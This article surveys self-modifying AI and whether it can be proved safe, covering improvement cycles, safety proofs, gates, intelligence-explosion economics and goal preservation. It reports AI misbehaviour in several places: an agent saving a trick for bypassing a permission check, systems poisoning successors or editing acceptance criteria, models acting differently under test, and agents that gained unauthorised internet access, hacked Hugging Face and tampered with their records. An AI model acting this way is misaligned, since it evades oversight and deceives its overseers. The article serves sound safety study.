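# Self-modifying AI and whether it can be proved safe

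## What self-modification involves and what proving it safe would mean

A self-modifying AI makes lasting changes to itself. It may edit its program code, adjust its weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine its behaviour), rewrite its stored notes and instructions, or build a new system to replace it. The changed version or replacement is called its successor. When the changes also improve the procedure that produces later changes, researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

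Programs that alter their own code are common, and most have nothing to do with intelligence. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to avoid being recognised by detection software, but still do what they did before. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, puts such programs on the lowest of three levels. Programs on the middle level tune themselves to perform better, usually with shrinking returns. For example, a tool that optimises programs for speed might gain 20 per cent the first time it is run on its own source code, 3 per cent the second time and soon nothing. A system on the top level "gets better at getting better". Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015. As of late 2026, researchers have built many systems that at least approach this level, nearly all of them around large language models.

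A long-standing view in AI safety is that a recursively self-improving system should be considered dangerous until someone proves it safe. Whether that is reasonable depends on exactly what the system changes and what the proof would establish, and people often leave both vague.

### Good's machine and the seed AI

The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, and by 1959 the statistician I. J. Good had described machines that design better machines. Muehlhauser (2012) collects both passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The most quoted version comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity,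 so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make.

That conclusion was conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers usually omit the condition, as a Gizmodo article points out. They also tend to omit Good's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building the machine early.

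Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave the name "seed AI" to an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. The paper also distinguishes between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, the improver changes the material it works on but stays practically the same itself. Human culture, for example, has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the human brain has hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve the improver. Yudkowsky expected that a seed AI would need a good deal of general intelligence before it could usefully improve itself, and that its programmers would do most of the work until then.

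### What a system can change

Most self-modifying systems now consist of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, sort the possible targets of improvement into the system's output, its model, its scaffold, its environment and its updater, meaning the mechanism that proposes, judges and installs changes (they call it the "improver"). A slightly finer division of the parts inside the system looks like this:

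| What changes | Example | Does the change last? | Does it make the process recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Redrafting an answer after criticism | No | No |
| Memory and prompts | Saving a standing instruction to run tests | Yes | Only where the text governs later changes |
| Scaffold | Adding a tool or rewriting workflow code | Yes | Only where the code belongs to the updater |
| Weights | Further training on the system's own successful work | Yes | Not while the updater stays fixed |
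| Training procedure | A new rule for choosing training examples | Yes | Not on the strictest definition |
| Updater | A new way of finding or judging changes | Yes | Yes, once later rounds use it |

Redrafting an answer is the only entry that does not count as self-modification, because a model that criticises its own draft and writes a better one starts the next task unchanged. Liu and colleagues do not count it even if someone keeps the better draft, since no reusable part of the system has changed.

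Persistence matters for safety as well as for definitions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that at first fail in the same way, by stumbling on a trick for getting around a permission check. One uses the trick once and retains nothing, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it in later work. A model trained on that work may also pick up the trick.

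A system can store a lesson of this kind as a tool, a written instruction, a memory entry, control code or a change to the weights, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats it as the same skill wherever it is stored. An overseer who watches only the weights can therefore miss many changes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a self-improving system as frozen weights plus changeable code, and concludes that frozen weights are not enough evidence that the system's changes will stay within predictable bounds. The frozen weights plausibly set some ultimate limit on quality, but that limit may be unknown. Turchin's *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018) adds hardware and the system's goals to the list of what can change.

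### The four-stage cycle

The most exact account of recursion is in an October 2026 survey. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, break each round of improvement into four stages:

1. Diagnosis: the system looks at its experience and feedback and identifies a weakness.
2. Proposal: it generates candidate changes.
3. Evaluation: it tests the candidates against acceptance criteria and decides which to accept.
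4. Installation: the accepted changes go into the successor, which keeps them for later rounds.

They then separate three things that a round can alter. The policy, *h*, is whatever does the task, which in practice means the model with its prompts, memory and tools. The inductive bias, *B*, is the set of choices that govern how the policy learns, such as which data to train on and what to optimise. The update function, *U*, is the procedure for revising *B*. With *E* for new experience, *F* for feedback and *t* for the number of completed rounds, the whole process is two lines, in which *A* stands for learning:

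hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

In the second line, *U* appears on both sides because the current update function produces the next one, which is then used in the following round. Pu and colleagues use "recursion" to mean applying the four stages to the update function itself.

The worked example is a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. It is presented in separate variants that can also be read as successive rounds. In the first round, the agent reviews its failures and finds the untested patches. Based on the number of failures, its updater proposes a new rule for choosing training examples, which favours corrected solutions to problems where the agent had skipped a test. A trial training run produces a new policy that passes evaluation, so the agent installs the rule. This changes how the agent learns from then on, but the updater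 stays the same. A simpler repair, a standing instruction in the prompt to run tests first, would have changed how the agent works but not how it learns.

In round two, the agent tries to improve its updater. Suppose it now concludes that choosing a single rule based on a failure count is a crude guess, and proposes to replace the counting method with a search over several candidate rules. One training run isn't enough to show whether the search finds better rules. The agent therefore runs full trial cycles with it and compares the resulting policies with those from the counting method, using the same criteria and total budget. If the search produces better policies, the agent installs it and uses the new updater in round three.

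Throughout the example, Pu and colleagues keep the acceptance criteria fixed, and the agent cannot change them. The definition of recursion does not require this. A system that may also edit its criteria can raise its scores by changing what counts as a pass, and any assurance based on the old criteria then no longer holds.

This strict definition excludes many systems that are called self-modifying. In meta-learning, where a system learns how to learn, and in automated machine learning, where software picks the learning algorithm, the inductive bias changes but the rule for changing it does not. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system that evolves both its task prompts and the prompts that mutate them, also does not meet the definition, because its outermost revision procedure is fixed. Liu and colleagues use a looser definition and list Promptbreeder among the self-referential methods.

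In many of these systems, one language model both does the tasks and writes the proposals, which creates a difficulty that the two equations understate. Training the model to code better may also make it a better updater, even though nobody has changed the update procedure. That is strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. Pu and colleagues allow for such shared parts and ask researchers to identify their effects in each role separately. Liu and colleagues add that a stronger successor is not evidence of a stronger updater, and that only a controlled comparison can provide such evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics, describes how to run one. Researchers give two updaters the same learner, with the same policy and memory, let each updater use its own update code, and measure how much the learner gains.

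### What a safety proof would contain

A proof that an AI system is safe is a proof about a mathematical object. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, name three components: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can audit, or at least a sound bound on the probability of failure. For a system that changes itself, "provably non-dangerous" then comes to four requirements:

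1. a mathematical model of the system and the part of the world it acts on;
2. a written safety property, *P*, that each version of the system either has or lacks;
3. a proof that the present version has *P*;
4. a proof that every permitted change preserves *P*.

The third and fourth requirements together form a mathematical induction. If the first version has *P*, and every permitted change takes a version with *P* to another version with *P*, then every later version has *P*. Computer scientists call such a property an invariant. This approach is attractive because nobody has to predict what the later versions will look like.

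Almost all the difficulty depends on which changes are "permitted". If the system may make any change, the fourth requirement is false for nearly every property worth having, because some change removes the safeguard. If it may make only the changes that its own check approves, the proof has to cover the check, including any approved change that would replace the check with a laxer one. *P* must therefore describe the updater as well as the outward behaviour, so that the successor has to behave acceptably and approve only acceptable successors of its own.

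Developers can meet the fourth requirement once and for all, or case by case. A Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful, works case by case, but proving a rewrite useful does not prove it safe. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a more practical case-by-case approach, in which the developers of an agent runtime re-ran the same safety checks on six successive releases, the last of which added self-improvement. These checks give no assurance about a seventh release until someone checks that one too.

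The first two requirements limit the value of any such proof. A theorem about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. They reply to critics that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair defence of stating the assumptions, but they may still be false.

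The property to be proved is harder still to specify. Engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance or medical device security, but "never give harmful advice" is difficult to define. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who takes it, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the system never give advice it believes is harmful, but that would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. *Provably safe systems* (2023) sensibly suggests starting with what is easy to specify, such as cybersecurity. A proof of such a property could be valuable, but it would not show that the system is non-dangerous in the ordinary sense.

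### Unproved, unsafe, and merely tested

A system without a safety proof may still be safe. It may have been proved to violate the safety property, or the question may be unsettled. Almost all software in daily use is unsettled in this way, sometimes because a proof is too hard but more often because nobody has tried. Presuming that such software is dangerous is a choice about who carries the burden of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to carry it once a system passes certain thresholds of risk or capability, by analogy with aircraft and nuclear plants. Someone can accept that rule and still think that a particular unproved system would probably have done no harm.

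Proving a violation is often easy, because one counterexample is enough and testing can find it. But *Provably safe systems* notes that evaluations "can prove the presence of problems, but not the absence of problems". OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model can even make it cryptographically hard to find without the trigger.

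Good statistics can strengthen the case that a system is safe, but they can't prove it. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles with no intervention, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is slightly generous, because at 95 per cent confidence the record excludes only rates above about three in a million. The inference also holds only for similar roads and similar drivers, and people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. A self-modifying system also changes itself, so the test record of one version is at best indirect evidence about its successor. Testing each version afresh can take many trials. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm that a new version plays 1 per cent better, with a score of perhaps 5,050 to 4,950. Ignoring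 draws, that score is only one standard deviation from an even split, and reaching two at the same win rate would take about 40,000 games.

A proof covers every case in the model, including cases nobody thought to test. It may be extremely hard to find, but checking it is mechanical, and according to *Provably safe systems* a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. The hope is that a powerful and untrusted AI could search for the proof while people rely only on the small checker. They would still have to read the specification and judge whether it expresses what they want.

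A third approach, between the two, is testing that limits the total chance of error. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes accepting an update when a statistical test supports it, rather than requiring a proof, and sets a limit on the chance of error over the whole run. With a limit of 5 per cent, for instance, the first test might risk 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25, and so on, so that the sum never passes 5 however many rounds follow. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting an update that fails to improve the chosen score is no higher than that limit. Whether the score captures safety again depends on whoever wrote it.

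### Sound and complete gates

The gate is the third stage of the cycle, the check that accepts or rejects a proposed change. In current systems it may be a set of regression tests, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a network trained to score outputs). *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) represents the gate as a function *V* that takes the current program *p* and a candidate *q*, always finishes, and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The true score, *J*, is how good a program is across everything it might do. There may be no way to compute *J*, so the gate measures a proxy score instead.

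A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that it ought to reject: whenever V(p, q) = 1, J(q) > J(p). It is complete if it never rejects a change that it ought to accept: whenever J(q) > J(p), V(p, q) = 1. Every decision falls into one of four cases:

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Change it ought to accept | Correct: the system improves | Missed improvement, which a complete gate never allows |
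| Change it ought to reject | False approval, which a sound gate never allows | Correct: the system stays as it was |

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A gate can be sound by rejecting every modification, which means the system never changes, or complete by accepting every modification, which provides no protection. Safety depends on soundness, but developers want completeness so that the system can improve, and this gives them an ongoing reason to loosen a strict gate.

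Moser and colleagues define both terms by improvement, which is not quite enough for a safety argument. An update can make a system better at its tasks while weakening its safeguards, and Pu and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can do this. The changes that a gate "ought to accept" must therefore also preserve the safety property. A gate can be sound by the standard of improvement but not by that of safety, or the reverse.

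Real gates make both kinds of error. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate by its false acceptance rate, the share of unsafe changes it accepts, and its true positive rate, the share of good changes it accepts. A sound gate has a false acceptance rate of zero. If the rate is even slightly higher, the risk accumulates over many rounds. For example, if a gate accepts one unsafe change in a hundred and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 300 unsafe changes is about 95 per cent.

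## The argument that self-improvement is a threshold for danger

Good's argument was about how intelligent machines could become. It takes more than that to show that they would be dangerous, since a very intelligent machine might still do what people want. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Improvement can feed on itself: better AI systems do better AI research, which produces still better systems.
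2. While this happens, people have less time and less ability to find and correct errors.
3. Successors can inherit the errors of the systems that built them.
4. A capable system with the wrong aims could do irreversible harm.

People usually make a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If all four premises hold, that stops working at about the time AI takes over its own development, so the evidence of safety has to come before then. This is why people call recursive self-improvement a threshold. *When AI builds itself*, from the leading developer Anthropic, accepts that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems.

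Much of the philosophical debate has been about the first premise. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists David Chalmers as a defender of the intelligence explosion hypothesis and David Thorstad as a critic who thinks its assumptions about accelerating growth lack support. More recently, economists have tried to quantify the premise.

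### When improvement speeds up

A feedback loop does not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that better AI may not be better at the research tasks that limit progress, and that more research may not produce better systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software engineers use to design better chips. Chips have improved quickly, but people still do much of the work. Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI may differ because it could replace people in a growing share of the work.

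Whether a loop accelerates depends on whether each round of improvement pays for the next. Economists study this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be software quality, for instance how much work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort increases growth. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles growth. Below 1, doubling the effort increases growth by less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If a fixed number of people do all the research, growth slows for any β above zero.

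If AI does all the research, doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises only when λ exceeds β.

Take λ = 1 and β = 0.8. A doubling of software quality doubles research effort, which on its own would double the growth rate. But ideas are now harder to find, and this divides the growth rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. On balance growth is about 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. With β = 1.25, the harder ideas divide the growth rate by about 2.38, and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the two cases soon look very different:

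| | λ = 1, β = 0.8 | λ = 1, β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 7.1 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 34 months |
| Total time for the first ten doublings | 35 months | 148 months |

In the faster case, an endless series of doublings takes only about 46 months in total, so software quality in the model becomes infinite by then. Nobody expects that to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the infinity depends on treating feedback as continuous. Each round of improvement actually takes time, which Ord calls the generation time, because a new model has to be trained or new code written and tested. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, and quality stays finite however large each gain is, though it could still grow faster than exponentially. Chan and colleagues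 note that training runs can take three months or more, which would allow about four generations a year, though developers can also improve a model after its main training run.

The assumption that *R* grows in proportion to *A* is also doubtful. It makes a more efficient AI equivalent to a larger number of researchers, and Ord calls the resulting growth a "labour explosion". Most people who talk about an intelligence explosion mean smarter researchers instead. A smarter researcher may achieve more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case the model understates the possible acceleration. But intelligence may also be harder to increase than efficiency.

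### Estimates and the dispute over computing power

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and for two of the three fields the 90 per cent interval extends well below 1.

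Chan and colleagues average these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. The value of λ looks odd, because economists normally cap it at 1, since doubling the number of researchers rarely more than doubles their output. If λ is set to 1 and the ratio of λ to β is kept the same, each doubling takes about 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years.

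Paper counts are a crude measure of effort, because language models also benefit from ideas in other fields. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, which combines OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. The growth rates they give imply an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

The larger dispute is about computing power, or compute, which researchers need to test their ideas. In an explosion driven by software alone, the supply of chips hardly grows, so more automated researchers would have to share the same number of experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard formula in which extra labour can partly make up for missing compute. They put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds, which means dividing *r* by three. All their central estimates then fall below 1.

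It is unclear whether labour can replace compute more easily than that. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can readily replace compute and below 1 if each needs the other. One version of their model gave 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. A second version, which counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

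The results rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. A wrong ratio would not matter if it were wrong by the same factor every year, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results.

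*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argued that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute. A reply on the forum LessWrong objected that researchers first found three of the main examples, including the transformer design behind today's language models, in experiments equivalent to about an hour on one modern chip, roughly ten million times smaller than a leading training run. The reply seems right that the size of the original experiment matters more than whether the invention pays off at small scale. But someone still has to work out which of the many ideas that look good in small tests will work at large scale, and that may be what needs the compute.

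Even a real bottleneck might allow a large speed-up. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through one formula that sceptics could use. Under it, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. That limit would rule out a runaway explosion, but a year's progress would still take only about 12 days, which offers little reassurance about the second premise.

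*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate. It drops the assumption that AI already does all the research and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both have to grow fast enough for an explosion to occur. If AI could do only half the tasks, even unlimited compute would raise research capacity no more than about sixfold with Tadepalli's figures, because people would still have to do the other half. The returns for each have to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that draw each uncertain figure at random, an explosion occurs 49 per cent of the time. The model covers only the compute that runs automated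 researchers and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so the true chance may be lower.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that each extra point would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them four times as productive, spread over 16 points of progress. The staff probably overestimated, so the true figure is probably lower, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising.

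Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) summarise their view of this work in a shorter note from July 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a fair reading of the estimates. It is a much weaker claim than Good's "unquestionably", but a serious possibility is enough for a presumption of danger.

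### Less time and less ability to correct errors

The second premise doesn't require an explosion. If progress were ten times faster, the field would advance about as much during a five-week safety review as it now does in a year. Ord expects faster progress to speed up the development of new capabilities more than safety research, companies' deliberations or society's response. Larger jumps between releases would also leave fewer chances to learn from systems dangerous enough to cause trouble but not catastrophe.

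How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Chan and colleagues expect that in computer security, attack and defence could both speed up, since both are mostly digital. In biology, though, AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to one person at a time. They also concede that AI could accelerate safety research and may become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does in general, which would give people more warning.

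People could also lose the ability to correct errors, even if they had the time. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers, if AI of that quality cost no more to run than today's systems. Such companies employ thousands of human researchers, so each person would have to supervise hundreds of automated ones. People who no longer do the research may gradually lose the expertise to judge it. Companies can use AI to supervise AI, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

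The premise assumes that developers let the process run at full speed. They could instead restrict it, and Ord's possible restrictions include pausing at set levels of capability and limiting how much a system may improve in a month. The growth models can't predict whether developers would do this while competitors pressed ahead, because that depends partly on politics.

### Inherited errors and compounding risk

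A system could pass errors on deliberately or by accident. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with its developers' aims, could "poison" the development of its successors. Ord adds that a single such system might corrupt every later one. This assumes that the system wants its successors to share its aims and knows how to ensure that they do. Both assumptions are disputed, and Peter Salib has argued that a capable AI might refuse to improve itself for fear of what its successor would want.

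A system can pass on an error without any motive to do so, as the coding agent did when it kept a trick that worked for evading a permission check. An error in the policy may disappear when developers train a new model from scratch, but a flaw in the updater or the gate can affect every later change. Good features can persist in the same way, so the third premise shows only that errors may accumulate.

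The case for demanding proof comes from multiplying small risks. Suppose that each change has a probability *p* of introducing an error that breaks the safety property. The chance that *n* changes in a row all avoid such an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. As with Dalrymple and colleagues' imperfect world model, a 1 in 1,000 risk leaves about a 37 per cent chance after 1,000 rounds. For a 99 per cent chance, the risk per change has to be about 1 in 100,000:

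| Number of changes | Chance of no error at 1 in 1,000 per change | Risk per change needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | practically zero | about 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | practically zero | about 1 in 100 billion |

As the first row shows, the result depends heavily on what counts as a change. A company that releases ten successive models can tolerate a risk per change that would ruin an agent that rewrites its own instructions every few minutes.

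The arithmetic also assumes that the risk stays the same from one change to the next, that errors are independent, and that nobody repairs them. None of these is safe to assume:

- **Constant risk.** If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every hundred changes, the system would have about an 87 per cent chance of never breaking, however many changes followed. A similar question arises about AI agents on long tasks. Ord once proposed that they fail at a constant rate, so that an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 per cent chance with a two-hour task. According to *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, Ord now thinks a critic is probably right that the rate declines. The risk from self-modification could equally rise, as changes become harder to understand.
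- **Independence.** Suppose that nine updaters in ten never make a safety-breaking error and the tenth makes one in every hundred changes. The average risk is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of getting through 1,000 changes is now about 90 per cent. The trouble is that nobody may know which kind of updater they have.
- **No repair.** If overseers catch and reverse 99 per cent of errors before they do harm, a 1 in 1,000 risk becomes 1 in 100,000, and the chance of surviving 1,000 changes goes back up to 99 per cent.

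Repair matters most because it is how engineers keep other complicated systems safe, but the second and fourth premises cast doubt on it. Overseers can't repair an error they don't notice, and repair comes too late if the error has already done irreversible harm. If an error weakens the checks, overseers will also catch a smaller share of errors. The compounding argument is therefore weak on its own but considerably stronger when combined with the other premises.

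### Steinhardt and Fallenstein on the need for proof

Benja Fallenstein and Jacob Steinhardt debated this question in 2013, in the comments under the LessWrong post "The inefficiency of theoretical discovery". Fallenstein worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the mathematics of self-modifying agents. Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in AI and program verification, doubted that this research addressed a real problem.

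Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to make itself superintelligent while keeping its values, through billions of mostly small changes, each judged by careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would end up broken or with very different values, unless it realised how much confidence each change required and gave up on making so many. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach that confidence for most of the changes. This is the compounding argument at its most extreme, since with a billion changes, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 100 billion.

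Steinhardt first replied that people predict themselves and others fairly reliably without proving anything, so someone needs to explain why AI would be different. Steinhardt also thought that proof, where needed, was easier than MIRI supposed, because the system can choose changes that are easy to check. Suppose it wants to replace the part of its program that selects actions. It can divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and make a list that covers every move between groups the new code could cause, along with some it never would. Checking a finite list like this is routine for a computer. Alternatively, the system could require a safety proof with every change. It would then reject some changes that are safe but unprovable, which Steinhardt didn't consider a great loss.

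Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started from the idea of requiring a proof with every change. The difficulty comes from the length of the chain of successors. The first system's designers can't examine the millionth system in detail, because a far more intelligent system will have designed it on principles they don't understand. They have to argue in general terms that each system builds only safe successors, and the first system must be able to make the same kind of argument. Fallenstein's concern was that a formal reasoner runs into a logical obstacle when it tries to trust its successor's proofs.

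On statistical testing, Steinhardt had argued elsewhere that there are cleverer ways to establish probable safety than running many independent trials. Fallenstein accepted that but couldn't see how they would help with a remote descendant that ran on vastly more hardware. Steinhardt still found the argument too abstract. MIRI had produced no concrete example, and Steinhardt's experience with program analysis suggested otherwise. Fallenstein could offer only simplified mathematical models, since nobody knew how to write down a real general AI.

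Fallenstein was right that checking one change in detail doesn't show what will happen after a million, and Steinhardt was right that nobody had shown that real systems would need so many unsupervised changes. But both were describing systems unlike the ones companies now build. When the change is further training, there is no readable new code to divide into cases, so Steinhardt's method is hard to apply and a full proof is even harder.

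Many engineers would reply that they make most things safe by testing them, watching them in use and fixing what fails. This is reasonable for a company that releases a few models a year and can withdraw one that misbehaves. It works less well as the number of changes grows. Testers would need to see about 300,000 independent changes without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk per change is below 1 in 100,000.

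Testing is also reliable only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote in a November 2026 entry in its *Notes* that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities. They often notice that the environment looks fake or that the task is a trap. A model that recognises a safety test might pass it and behave differently elsewhere. Proof avoids this problem, but only for properties that someone can state and prove. For most of what people want from an AI system, the practical choice is between better testing and making fewer or slower changes.

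### Danger without self-improvement

The fourth premise doesn't depend on self-improvement. A system with the wrong aims is dangerous because of what it can do, however it gained that ability. In about two years, for example, Go-playing programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky, who had argued for sudden leaps mainly on the basis of self-improvement, later took this as evidence that such leaps don't require it. People had just improved and simplified the programs' design. Some of the programs learned by playing against themselves, but their learning procedure stayed fixed, so they were not recursively self-improving in the strict sense.

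A recent incident shows more directly that AI agents can be dangerous without improving themselves. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on tests of their hacking skills. Instead, the agents coordinated with one another, gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

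Self-improvement can also be harmless, as when a program can do nothing except speed up its own code. Rapid progress in AI research also need not mean rapid progress in everything. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration might stay confined to narrow skills such as optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, and do much less for the broader abilities that matter in the wider economy. Narrow skills can still be dangerous, though, as the hacking case shows.

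Defenders of the threshold can reply that danger may well begin earlier, but that the threshold marks the point where people lose the ability to correct mistakes. OpenAI and outside investigators studied the Hugging Face incident afterwards, and developers can use what they learned when they build the next model. This would be much harder if AI systems were building that model with little supervision. This is a good reply, but it means that supervision is what we should monitor, and human supervision can decline gradually without any system rewriting itself.

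The threshold is also unclear, because people define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Whitfill and Cunningham found that some use the term for any feedback from AI into AI development, others only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and others only for a fully autonomous process. The industry crossed the threshold years ago under the first definition, but under the last it might not cross it until well after people had lost effective control. Chan and colleagues instead suggest stricter reporting and auditing for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above a set level of it. This rule would cover a model that greatly speeds up AI research without altering itself, but not a compiler that makes its own code run faster.

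## Whether an agent would keep its goals while rewriting itself

A misaligned system would deliberately corrupt its successors only if it wanted them to share its aims. The standard reason to expect that it would comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving AI systems will protect their goals from change. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

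An agent with a goal chooses actions by their expected effect on that goal. Changing the goal is also an action, and it affects everything the agent does afterwards. If the agent would then pursue something else, its present goal would probably suffer, so it would judge the change to be bad. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. An agent that foresees such a change has a reason to guard its goal, and to work out exactly what that goal is before it edits itself. The agent doesn't need feelings for this argument to apply; it only needs to act so as to bring its goal about.

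Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent has to store its utility function, the numerical score it gives to outcomes, somewhere in the physical world. An agent whose goal refers to the stored function itself might do best by altering it. An agent short of storage might delete parts of the function it never expects to use. In the third and more realistic exception, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict might adopt a desire for costly revenge and let its opponents see it, to deter them from attacking.

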